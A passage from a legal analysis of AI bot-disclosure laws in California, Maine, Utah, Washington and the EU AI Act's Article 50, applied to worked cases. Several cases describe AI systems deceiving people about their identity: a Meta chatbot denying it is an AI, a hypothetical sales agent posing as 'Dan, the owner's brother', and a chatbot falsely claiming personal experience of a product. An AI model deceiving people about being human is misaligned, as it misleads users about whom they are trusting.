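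The definitions do not support the claim, because the ten-million figure is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition does not use. The prohibition applies to bots that communicate "online", which the statute defines as appearing on any public-facing website or application, with no minimum size. "Online platform" is otherwise used only in section 17942(c), under which the law imposes no duty on companies that provide such platforms, including web hosts and internet service providers. The threshold therefore limits an exemption, and the law can apply to a chatbot on a small shop's website.

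The bill's history may explain the mistake. An earlier draft defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", which could then be of any size. The amendments of 24 August 2018, in another version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), added the ten-million threshold to the definition of a platform, but they also rewrote the definition of a bot and removed its reference to platforms. If that reference had stayed, the common claim would be right. The law's superseded wording is easy to mistake for current law. For example, the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis quotes the old definition of a bot as existing law.

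### Who can enforce the law

SB 1001 contains no penalty and does not name an enforcer. Lawyers expect prosecutors to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them sue over breaches of other statutes. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* gives this power to the state attorney general, district attorneys and, under certain conditions, county and city lawyers. The legislature's *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter* allows a court to impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted every deceived recipient as a separate violation, a bot that misled 1,000 Californians could cost its operator up to $2.5 million.

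Private individuals have fewer options. They can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to seek injunctions and the return of their money. Schwartz thought a court was unlikely to let them sue under SB 1001 itself, because he found no sign in the bill's history that the legislature intended private lawsuits. Deceived buyers could also sue for fraud, but they would have to show that they were justified in relying on the bot's statement.

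Voters are in a weaker position than buyers because someone who voted because of a bot's lies has usually lost no money. It is also unclear how well the Unfair Competition Law fits political bots, since the California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud* page describes the law as covering unlawful, unfair or fraudulent *business* practices. A company paid to run a campaign's accounts is presumably engaged in a business practice, but a volunteer with a political bot may not be. The legislature expected little enforcement of any kind. It estimated that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

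### Five cases

The table applies the elements to five situations. All the listeners are in California, and none of the operators gives a notice.

| Case | Automated account? | Intent to mislead about identity? | Deception about content? | Sale or vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales chatbot with a human name | Probably | Arguable | Only if it misleads about more than its identity | Yes |
| Automated account urging a vote | Yes | Yes, if it poses as a voter | Only if it misleads about more than its identity | Yes |
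| Person posting AI-written campaign text | No | Not about a bot | Possibly | Yes |
| Automated account arguing policy with no vote in view | Yes | Yes, if it poses as a citizen | Possibly | No |
| AI agent that invents a human identity | Yes | No | Not by the operator | Depends on the task |

Suppose a shop's website has a chat window in which "Grace", a language model, answers questions. The name is weak evidence of an intent to mislead, because many openly artificial assistants have human names. A photograph of an employee would be stronger evidence. If Grace describes a vacuum cleaner accurately and recommends it, the shop can argue that it deceived nobody about the content of the messages, and it probably escapes liability. If the shop has set Grace to tell customers that she has owned the same model for two years, it cannot make that argument, because the statement is false and helps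 to sell the product. It would still be unclear whether a chat window counts as an "account".

An automated social media account that posts "Vote no on Measure 12" is in a similar position. The post makes no factual claim, so it is hard to show that it deceives anyone about its content. "As a nurse at the county hospital, I'm voting no" does make a false claim, because the nurse does not exist. A careful operator would leave out the biography, but readers might still take the post for a neighbour's sincere view and give it undeserved weight.

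A volunteer who asks a language model for fifty campaign posts and publishes them personally is not running a bot under the law's definition, because the posts are the result of a person. This is true even if the posts are false and readers would want to know where they came from. It is unclear how little the person can do before the definition applies. Someone who approves hundreds of posts a day without reading them might still claim that a person posted them. EFF pointed out in 2018 that it is often hard to tell whether an account is controlled by a bot, a human or both.

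An account that argues for higher fuel taxes when no fuel tax measure is on the ballot falls outside the law because it seeks neither a sale nor a vote. Cooley's point about indirect influence suggests that a prosecutor might have a case if an election were close and the candidates disagreed about fuel taxes. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit would fall outside the law for the same reason. Because the researchers read every comment before posting it, they could also have argued that the accounts were not bots.

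The legislators of 2018 were least likely to foresee the case of AI agents. An operator might tell an agent to find buyers for a used car, and the agent might introduce itself to them as "Dan, the owner's brother" without being told to. The prohibition concerns the intent of the person who uses the bot, and the statute's definition of a person does not include software. Because the operator did not intend the deception, the operator has not violated the prohibition. A court might infer intent, however, if the operator learned what the agent was doing and let it continue.

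Chatbots do sometimes deny being AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine *WIRED*, in which a reporter asked "Max", a chef character on Meta's messaging services, whether it was an AI. It replied that it was "the real deal", with "No AI here". Meta had designed the character, so the chatbot did not invent its identity entirely on its own, and Meta pointed out that a label at the start of the chat told users that AI generated the messages. Under SB 1001, such a label would probably protect the operator despite the later denial, although a court could decide that a notice the bot goes on to contradict is not reasonably designed to inform anyone.

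### AB 410, the attempt to widen the law

In February 2025 Lori Wilson, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a bill to close several of these gaps. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot

- discloses that it is a bot when it first communicates with someone,
- answers truthfully if that person asks whether it is a bot or a human, and
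- does not try to mislead the person about its identity.

These duties do not depend on the operator's intent, on whether the message is true or on whether it concerns a sale or vote. The bill also named the public lawyers who could enforce it, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation and repealed the exemption for online platforms. It would have covered all five cases above except the volunteer with fifty AI-written posts. It would have reached the agent that calls itself Dan because the operator would have had to prevent the agent from misleading people.

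The bill became narrower as it advanced. Its final definition covered only accounts and applications that a reasonable person could believe to be human, and only if their output came from generative AI. Wilson also agreed to exempt bots that work under some human oversight. This would have given operators an easy way to avoid the duty to disclose, since an employee can approve messages much faster than write them.

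AB 410 had little formal opposition. Microsoft supported it, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it by 13 to 0. In August it reached the Senate's Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills. The committee's *AB 410* (2025) warned that new penalties could lead to more lawsuits, with unknown but potentially significant court costs. An eight-hour day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time. On 29 August the committee held the bill, which kept it from a full Senate vote, and the bill's official history gives no reason.

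GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 410* (2025), still listed the bill in the same committee in late August 2026. California's legislature had until the end of that month to pass bills from its 2025–2026 session, so AB 410 has almost certainly lapsed. SB 1001 therefore remains the state's general bot law, alongside narrower laws on particular kinds of chatbot.

### Maine: a consumer might be misled

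Other states trigger the duty to disclose differently. Maine's governor signed a law on 12 June 2025 that requires a business to give notice when it uses technology that could deceive a "reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a real person (Verrill, *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies to chatbots and "any other computer technology" in trade and commerce. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and breaking the law also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

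Maine's law bases the duty to disclose on what a consumer would believe, rather than on what the operator intended, as California's does. The shop with the chatbot called Grace would have to disclose in Maine even if everything Grace said was true. So would the owner of the agent that had invented a brother, if the owner was selling cars as a business. Maine's test suits source discounting much better because the duty arises when a listener is likely to mistake the source. Maine's law doesn't cover political messages.

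Judging by the Turing test results, capable chatbots will usually meet Maine's standard for requiring disclosure. But that standard depends on what a reasonable consumer expects, which can change. If most customers assume that every chat window contains an AI, a shop could argue that its chatbot no longer misleads a reasonable consumer. If the argument succeeded, the minority who still assumed they were talking to a person would lose the notice, although they need it most.

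### Utah: the user asks, or the subject is sensitive

Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in an ordinary consumer transaction has to disclose this only if the consumer asks. The consumer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other side is a human or an AI.

A duty to disclose an AI when asked helps people who are already suspicious. Someone who notices an odd phrase can find out with one question, if the operator obeys the law. The duty doesn't help people who never think to ask. Some who do ask may also word the question too vaguely. A customer might type "Are you really there?", but an operator could deny that this is a clear request.

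Utah's stricter duty applies to regulated occupations, those that require a state licence or certificate. Providers in these occupations must prominently disclose their use of AI in "high-risk" interactions, even if nobody asks. The notice must come at the start of a spoken conversation and before a written one (Utah Legislature, 2025). The original law required such a notice from every regulated business that used generative AI with consumers, but the legislature narrowed it in 2025 (Davis Polk, *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*).

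Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) defends the distinction on the grounds that people are more likely to rely on advice in a regulated profession and less likely to suspect that an AI is giving it. Both are good reasons to require a notice, because discounting a message helps people more when they rely on it heavily and when they are likely to have mistaken its source. But people are also persuaded in settings that require no licence, and in most of those cases Utah relies on consumers to suspect an AI on their own.

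The Utah Legislature's *Safe harbor* section also protects a business from enforcement of these duties if its AI clearly and conspicuously discloses what it is from the outset. A cautious company will find this simpler than training a system to recognise every clear and unambiguous request for disclosure, so the law may lead businesses to disclose more often than it requires.

Utah also bars a mental health chatbot from advertising a specific product during a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). This rule comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent than anything in the other statutes, because a user who sees the notice learns that someone is trying to sell them something.

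### Companion chatbots: reminders at intervals

California, New York and Washington have separate laws for companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

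Washington's law applies from 1 January 2027 and is stricter. The first draft before the Washington State Legislature required a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, but the final law requires one in every case. The notice must be repeated every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that operators must also take measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, which would cover a denial like Max's. Users can sue for damages under the state's Consumer Protection Act, according to Mayer Brown (2026), whereas California's bot law does not itself give them a right to sue.

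It is unclear whether these reminders help people discount AI messages. Most people who download a companion app already know that it is an AI, and a rational listener would learn nothing from being told again. The case for reminders is that people lose sight of what they know, and a periodic notice might interrupt the gradual growth of trust that *Risks from AI persuasion* described. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy made a similar argument to California legislators in support of AB 410, saying that notices would interrupt the user's "immersion".

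A reminder that the companion is artificial does not disclose what its operator wants, which may be more hours of use or a paid subscription. Washington's law addresses part of this problem. Operators that know a user is a minor, or direct the chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. This protects minors whether or not they can discount what the chatbot says. However, the law does not cover many of the systems that might be used to persuade people. According to Hunton, its exclusions include general virtual assistants and certain business bots.

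### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, which gives American legislators a reason to write narrow disclosure laws. The first versions of SB 1001 were much broader than the law that passed and also imposed duties on platforms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis of an early draft, describes a requirement that platforms let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the attorney general.

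EFF opposed these versions in two letters. In May 2018 it argued that bots often carry people's speech, "processed through a computer program", and that the First Amendment protects this speech (EFF 2018). Its examples included bots that post poetry, political facts or satire. Courts look closely at laws that make people say things they otherwise wouldn't. A compulsory label can also spoil the message, as it would for an artist whose work depends on leaving people unsure whether an account is human.

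EFF also thought the bill would fail the more lenient test that courts apply to rules that do not depend on what a speaker says. Such a rule must be narrowly tailored to an important government interest and leave speakers other good ways to communicate. EFF accepted that consumer and political manipulation might be an important enough problem, but saw no reason why addressing it should require a poet to disclose a bot.

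The letter's other main objection concerned anonymity, which American courts protect, particularly in political speech. A "bot" label does not name anyone, as EFF conceded in its later post, but a person wrongly labelled a bot might have to prove who they were to get the label removed. Someone criticising an employer or a government might prefer to give up the account. The draft gave platforms 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot, and the signals they could use, such as typing rhythm or mouse movements, might wrongly flag people who dictate their posts because of a disability.

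In an earlier letter (2018), EFF challenged the purpose of bot-disclosure laws. It argued that the bill worked by prompting users to discount labelled accounts, and that a label that stops people listening can harm a speaker as much as a ban. People who wanted to silence an opponent could report the account as a bot and leave the platform to act on the report. This is a strong argument against labelling the wrong accounts but a weaker one against accurate labels, since a speaker has a poor claim to credibility that depends on a false belief about who is speaking.

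The legislature removed the platform duties and limited the prohibition to deception about sales and votes, and EFF then called the result a "crucial victory". The limits that leave so many bots outside the law are therefore largely there to protect it from a constitutional challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine drew the same conclusion in 2018, describing the final version as significantly narrower, seemingly to avoid such a challenge.

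### Replies to the objections

EFF again objected to a disclosure requirement for all bots when California considered AB 410. In response, the Assembly committee first argued that an AI system has no First Amendment rights, so a disclosure law can violate only the rights of a human who speaks through it. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies decide what to show users. Barrett suggested that the link between a person's constitutional rights and a machine's output may weaken as the machine makes more of the choices.

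The committee used this idea to distinguish older bots from newer ones. A scripted chatbot can give only the answers its programmer wrote, so its output is clearly that person's speech. The operator of a language model does not know in advance what the model will write. The committee thought this difference made the law easier to defend than it would have been in 2018. The final definition in AB 410 draws the same distinction by covering only generative AI.

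This reply is weakest for the bots where disclosure matters most. The committee itself quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who think that AI output may well carry a person's ideas if that person has carefully shaped it to express their views. A campaign does something of this kind when it instructs a model to argue for one candidate, in a chosen tone and with chosen facts. The output of such a system, with its fixed message, has a much stronger link to human speech than the output of a chatbot that answers whatever people ask.

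The committee also argued that, whoever is speaking, a bot-disclosure rule requires one fact and does not limit what else a bot can discuss. It quoted a 2018 federal appeals court decision, *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*, which said that courts apply less scrutiny to disclosure requirements and "routinely" uphold them. This precedent is weaker support than it seems, because the case was about charities that had to give the state their donors' names, and a rule that makes speakers add words to their own messages is more intrusive. The federal appeals court that covers California does not always uphold compelled disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

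No court appears to have decided whether SB 1001 or any of the newer bot-disclosure laws is constitutional, but two 2025 rulings are relevant. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined, in an early ruling, to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. This favours the committee's view, although the judge did not settle the point. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content, even though parodists could avoid liability by adding a label. A bot-disclosure rule should be easier to defend because it applies whatever the message is, whereas that law singled out messages by what they depicted. Still, the ruling shows that a law that restricts too much speech can be struck down even if it offers the option of a label.

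A legislator who wants a broad disclosure duty could reduce the risk by limiting the duty to bots that a reasonable person would take for human, as AB 410 did, and by exempting art and satire, which AB 410 did not do. A requirement to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks would be easier to justify than a label on every post, because it doesn't change the speaker's own message. But it would protect fewer people, as Utah's law illustrates.

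### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all of these state laws but does not appear to have done so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) reported. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

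## Deciding who must disclose: Article 50 of the EU AI Act

California's law prohibits a particular kind of deception, while the European Union regulates AI systems much as it regulates other products. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The operator of a chatbot or social media account is usually the deployer, and a company that builds a chatbot for its own website is both provider and deployer.

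In the consolidated text of the law on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, four paragraphs bear on source discounting:

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable as AI-generated |
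| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| 50(5) | Provider and deployer | Give this information clearly, and no later than the first interaction or exposure |

Unlike SB 1001, Article 50 does not require an intent to deceive. A provider can break paragraph 1 by releasing a chatbot that doesn't tell people it is an AI, even if everything the chatbot writes is true and nobody buys anything or votes. Because this duty falls on the maker, the notice can be built into the product before any operator decides whether to disclose. But an operator who builds a system in secret is also its maker, so no other company is there to add the notice.

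The most detailed explanation of these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act with final authority, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The Commission says the notice in Article 50(1) should help people avoid relying too heavily on AI systems and "calibrate their trust" in what they read, which is close to source discounting.

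### Systems that interact with people

Article 50(1) covers systems that interact with people directly. The European Commission takes this to mean a two-way exchange, in which the system can respond to what a person writes, says or does. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the AI may start the exchange. Customer-support chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and bots on social networks all count. Article 50(1) does not cover an ordinary out-of-office email, because the program that sends it is not an AI system under the Act.

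The word "directly" excludes AI text that reaches people through a human. If an employee reads an AI-suggested reply and sends it to a customer, the customer is dealing with the employee, and the company need not mention the AI. A company might try to exploit this by paying someone to click "approve" all day, as the exemption for human oversight in California's AB 410 might have allowed. The Commission tries to prevent this by exempting a reply only if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the customer's main partner in the conversation. But its guidelines contain no test of a proper review for chat messages, so an employee who spends three seconds on each reply would be a borderline case.

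Providers can choose the form of the notice. A banner with the words "You are interacting with an AI system" would do, as would a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. The Commission considers the following insufficient on their own:

- a clause in the terms and conditions,
- a mark that only software can read,
- an ambiguous name such as "assistant",
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI",
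- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, for example with AI companions, systems that children use, and financial or health advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems from the conversation to be confused about it. On this reading, a provider whose chatbot denied being an AI, as Meta's "Max" did, would break the law even if the chat began with an accurate label.

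All of these are identity disclosures. Article 50(1) does not require disclosure of the goal an operator has given its chatbot, although in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment only disclosing that goal weakened the chatbot's effect.

### When an AI is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. A loose reading would remove most of the duty, because most people now know that a chat window may contain an AI. The European Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with.

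The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers whether an average member of that audience would recognise that it is AI in the circumstances. A human profile picture, a natural voice and personal replies make recognition less likely. Examples of obvious AI include a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot whose answers people might attribute to a human needs a notice.

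The Commission adds that a provider cannot use the exception if the general public can access the system and some of those people, such as children or the elderly, are less likely to recognise that it is an AI. Read literally, this would require a notice even in an app that people open to talk to an AI. A company could object that the law refers to a well-informed person, not the least informed one, and a court might agree.

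Still, the strict reading avoids a weakness in Maine's law, under which a shop might argue that it needs no notice once most customers expect AI in chat windows. The Commission rejects this argument in advance because people who know that chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it. Jones and Bergen's Turing test results support the Commission's reasoning.

Article 50(1) also exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crimes, such as an AI undercover agent. But a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still needs a notice.

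### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) covers AI output wherever it ends up, including text that a person copies and sends as their own. Providers must mark the output so that software can recognise it, though readers normally can't see the mark. The European Commission divides this into two duties, inserting the mark and ensuring that people exposed to the content can detect it and get a result they can read.

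Article 50(5) requires the information to arrive by first exposure. For marks, the Commission defines first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to verify a piece of content opens the detection tool, rather than when they first see the text. The mark therefore directly helps only people who are already suspicious, as does Utah's duty to answer when asked.

Platforms could help everyone else by checking for marks and showing labels. The Commission encourages this, but a platform that only distributes other people's content has no duties under Article 50. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure, but that item does not mention text.

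Providers don't have to mark source code, very short outputs such as single words, or the results of standard editing. The Commission treats grammar corrections, light polishing and translation as exempt, but not summaries and paraphrases that change the style and meaning. These exemptions are reasonable for source discounting, since a person still chose what to say, but they mean that AI may have been used on unmarked text.

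### Deepfakes and published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label some content. The first category is deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of an invented nurse can be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The test is how the content would appear to its likely audience, regardless of the deployer's intentions.

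If a deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This partly addresses EFF's objection about art, because the artist must still disclose but can decide, within reason, where to put the notice.

AI text needs a visible label only if the deployer publishes it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Commission explains each part of this phrase:

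- Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group are not published.
- Text informs the public if it communicates knowledge, opinions or facts. Some short texts do not communicate enough to count.
- Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and other subjects that merit public debate.

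Much persuasive text doesn't meet these conditions. A company can use AI to write advertisements and product descriptions without a label, unless the text makes claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. An AI-written restaurant review is public, but the quality of a restaurant's food is hardly a matter for public debate. EU consumer law may still prohibit such a review as misleading. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is not published, although under Article 50(1) the user would normally know that it came from an AI.

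### The exception for text that a human has reviewed

Even AI text on a matter of public interest needs no visible label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception matters most for persuasion because it can exempt any article from labelling, however much of it an AI wrote.

Under the European Commission's standard for the review, a person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control requires an editor with the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review, a quick approval or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

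The second condition requires a person or organisation to hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission adds that the public should be able to find out who this is and how to contact them, but it accepts a website's terms and conditions as a place to give this information. It does not accept them as a place to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, because people often don't read the terms. Readers can therefore find out who is responsible for an article, but nothing prompts them to check.

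The case for the exception is strongest for established newspapers. Their readers can judge an article by the paper's record and political leanings, and the publisher risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit if the article is false. If journalists use AI for many routine tasks, readers would also learn little about any one article from a label that appeared on all of them.

But the exception also covers publishers with an obvious interest in what readers believe. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated sustainability report that a listed company publishes after its compliance staff have reviewed it. A lobbying group could have an employee check its AI-written articles and publish them without a label, as long as the review was genuine. Readers who know that the group published the articles can discount them for its motives, but they won't learn that it can produce a hundred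 different articles at little cost. They may take a large number of articles as a sign that many people have thought about the issue and agree.

### People and organisations without a duty to label

Individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not have to label what they post. An activity that regularly earns money counts as professional. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media. The exemption depends on the person's purpose, not the size of the audience, so it could cover a post that reaches millions. It removes only the deployer's duties, so the provider of the tool must still mark its output.

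When a company commissions an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to the agency, the agency is the deployer and the company is not. This is also true when the agency employs freelancers under its control.

The Act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. Researchers testing whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's therefore need not tell participants which voice is which. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit might have qualified for the exemption if it had come under the Act. It is unclear whether the exemption covers an existing language model that researchers adapt with their own instructions. The Commission notes that ethical standards and data protection law apply regardless.

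### The Code of Practice

A separate Code of Practice contains practical rules for marks and visible labels. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary. Independent experts wrote the Code, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). It covers the duties in Article 50(2) and 50(4) but does not provide a way to prove compliance with Article 50(1), so a chatbot's maker has to rely on the law and the guidelines for the notice in the chat window.

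The Code's section for deployers advises them on how to design, place and present labels. An annex offers an EU icon in three variants, which the European Commission describes as optional. The law firm Slaughter and May says that deployers who sign the Code must use either this icon or an equivalent label. A shared icon could make labels easier to recognise, since readers would need to learn only one symbol.

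Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the law. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory follows the Code, and they may count its efforts in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign can comply in other ways, but according to the guidelines it should explain how its measures work, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and expect more requests for information.

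These incentives work on companies that expect authorities to examine them. An operator who hides its use of AI has no reason to sign, because signing would draw attention to that use.

### Dates, enforcement and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that were already on the market. The only exception is the duty to mark output under Article 50(2). The AI Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, gives providers of generative systems released before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with it. A chatbot released in 2025 has therefore had to identify itself to users since August, but its text doesn't need a mark until December. Deployers' duty to label text applies only to text they publish on or after 2 August, even if they generated it earlier.

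Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, to enforce Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large AI developer's chatbot. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative or in response to a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, even if they have lost no money by it.

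The European Commission gives the maximum fine as €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The 3% limit is higher for businesses with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. A breach doesn't require intent, but authorities can consider whether it was intentional or negligent when they set the fine.

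### A customer-service chatbot

Suppose the shop with "Grace", the language model in its chat window, is in Lyon instead of California. Customers must be told that Grace is an AI, whether or not it describes the vacuum cleaner accurately. The shop can hardly claim that Grace is obviously an AI when it has a human name and anyone can use it. If Grace also has a realistic AI-generated portrait, the shop probably has to label the picture as a deepfake.

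Grace's provider is responsible for the notice in the chat. If the shop had Grace developed and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider. If the shop bought a finished product, the provider is the software company that sold it, and the shop has no duty of its own under Article 50(1).

This creates a problem if the software company includes a notice and the shop hides it. The European Commission makes providers responsible for keeping people informed as long as the system is in use, but a software company may not know what a shop has done to its chat window. A business that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. An authority could argue that the shop did this by removing the notice, although the Commission's example of a modification is additional training, a much larger change. A drafter could close this gap by also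 prohibiting deployers from removing a notice.

### An AI agent that emails strangers

A car owner tells an AI agent to find a buyer, and the agent emails 200 strangers and answers their questions. Article 50 requires the agent's provider to design it to identify itself as an AI, for example with a label at the top of each email. Because the provider can't know in advance whom the agent will contact, the European Commission wants agents to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. If the agent introduced itself as "Dan, the owner's brother", the provider could be liable for building an agent that does this, whatever the owner intended.

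The Commission also wants an agent to disclose whom it acts for. This part of the guidelines comes closest to an intent disclosure, since someone who knows that the agent works for the seller can guess why it praises the car. However, Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but did not name the seller could argue that it had complied with the law.

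The owner could avoid the notice by having a chatbot write the email and then sending it personally. The strangers would read the same words, but they would be dealing with the owner, and private correspondence doesn't count as published text. The chatbot's provider would still have to mark the output, but a recipient would notice the mark only if it survived being copied into an email and they looked for it.

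It is less clear whether Article 50 covers bulk email. A system that writes and sends thousands of personalised messages but can't process the replies may not count as interacting with people, because the Commission requires a two-way exchange. If each message goes to one person, it may also count as private correspondence. If both are true, neither the duty to identify the AI nor the duty to label published text would apply.

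### An AI-drafted opinion article

A newspaper editor asks a language model to write an opinion piece against a planned airport. The editor checks the facts, cuts a paragraph and publishes the piece. Article 50(4) covers the piece in principle because the piece gives the public an opinion on a matter of public interest. But the editor has reviewed the substance and the newspaper is responsible for publication, so the newspaper doesn't have to label it. If the editor had corrected only the spelling, or had asked the model to rewrite the argument after approving it, the newspaper would have had to label the piece.

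How much readers lose depends on the quality of the review. In the first section's worked example, suppose that an editor stops 80% of the AI persuader's false claims and none of its true ones. After reading a claim that the editor let through, a reader who started at 0.5 should believe it with probability

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

This is slightly more than the 0.80 for an honest human's word. If the editor stops nothing, the answer remains 0.5. Readers see the same unlabelled article in both cases, so they have to judge the review by what they know of the newspaper.

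A fact-check also does little to prevent an article from selecting facts that favor one side, since all of those facts can be true. The European Commission requires a review of substance and sources but not a balanced article. Readers of opinion pages generally expect one-sidedness from human authors too, so a missing AI label does less harm there than in a text that appears neutral.

### An AI-run account in an election campaign

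An automated social media account that posts about an election and answers people who reply falls under two paragraphs of Article 50. Its answers fall under Article 50(1), because the European Commission lists bots on social networks as interactive systems. Its posts fall under Article 50(4), because they are public and concern politics. If nobody reviews the posts, the deployer must label them, whether or not they are true.

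The shortest posts may not require disclosure. "Vote no on Measure 12" expresses an opinion, but an authority might decide that it contains too little to inform anyone. "As a nurse at the county hospital, I'm voting no" is more likely to count as informing people because it gives them a reason to trust the speaker. An AI-generated portrait of the nurse on the account would probably need its own label as a deepfake.

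A campaign could try to use the exception for human review. Someone would then have to check the substance of every post, and on the Commission's reading the campaign should publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. A campaign that wants its account to look like an independent voter's can't easily publish those details. If it does, readers can find out which campaign is behind the posts, which may help them discount the posts more than an AI label would.

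A volunteer who acts alone and earns nothing from the account probably has no duty to label its posts. If the volunteer acts on behalf of a party or a professional campaign, that organisation must label them. A foreign operator must also comply if it expects people in the EU to see the posts.

If the volunteer runs the account with a commercial bot, Article 50 requires the bot's provider to design it to identify itself in conversations. An operator who builds a bot on an openly available model has no separate bot provider, and Article 50 does not apply to the maker of a model as such. The operator may then be the bot's provider, and the personal exemption doesn't remove a provider's duties. But the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and a secret operator could claim to have used neither. An authority would first have to find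 the operator, and could then argue that hiding one's name should not exempt anyone from a transparency law.

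## Getting the notice to the listener

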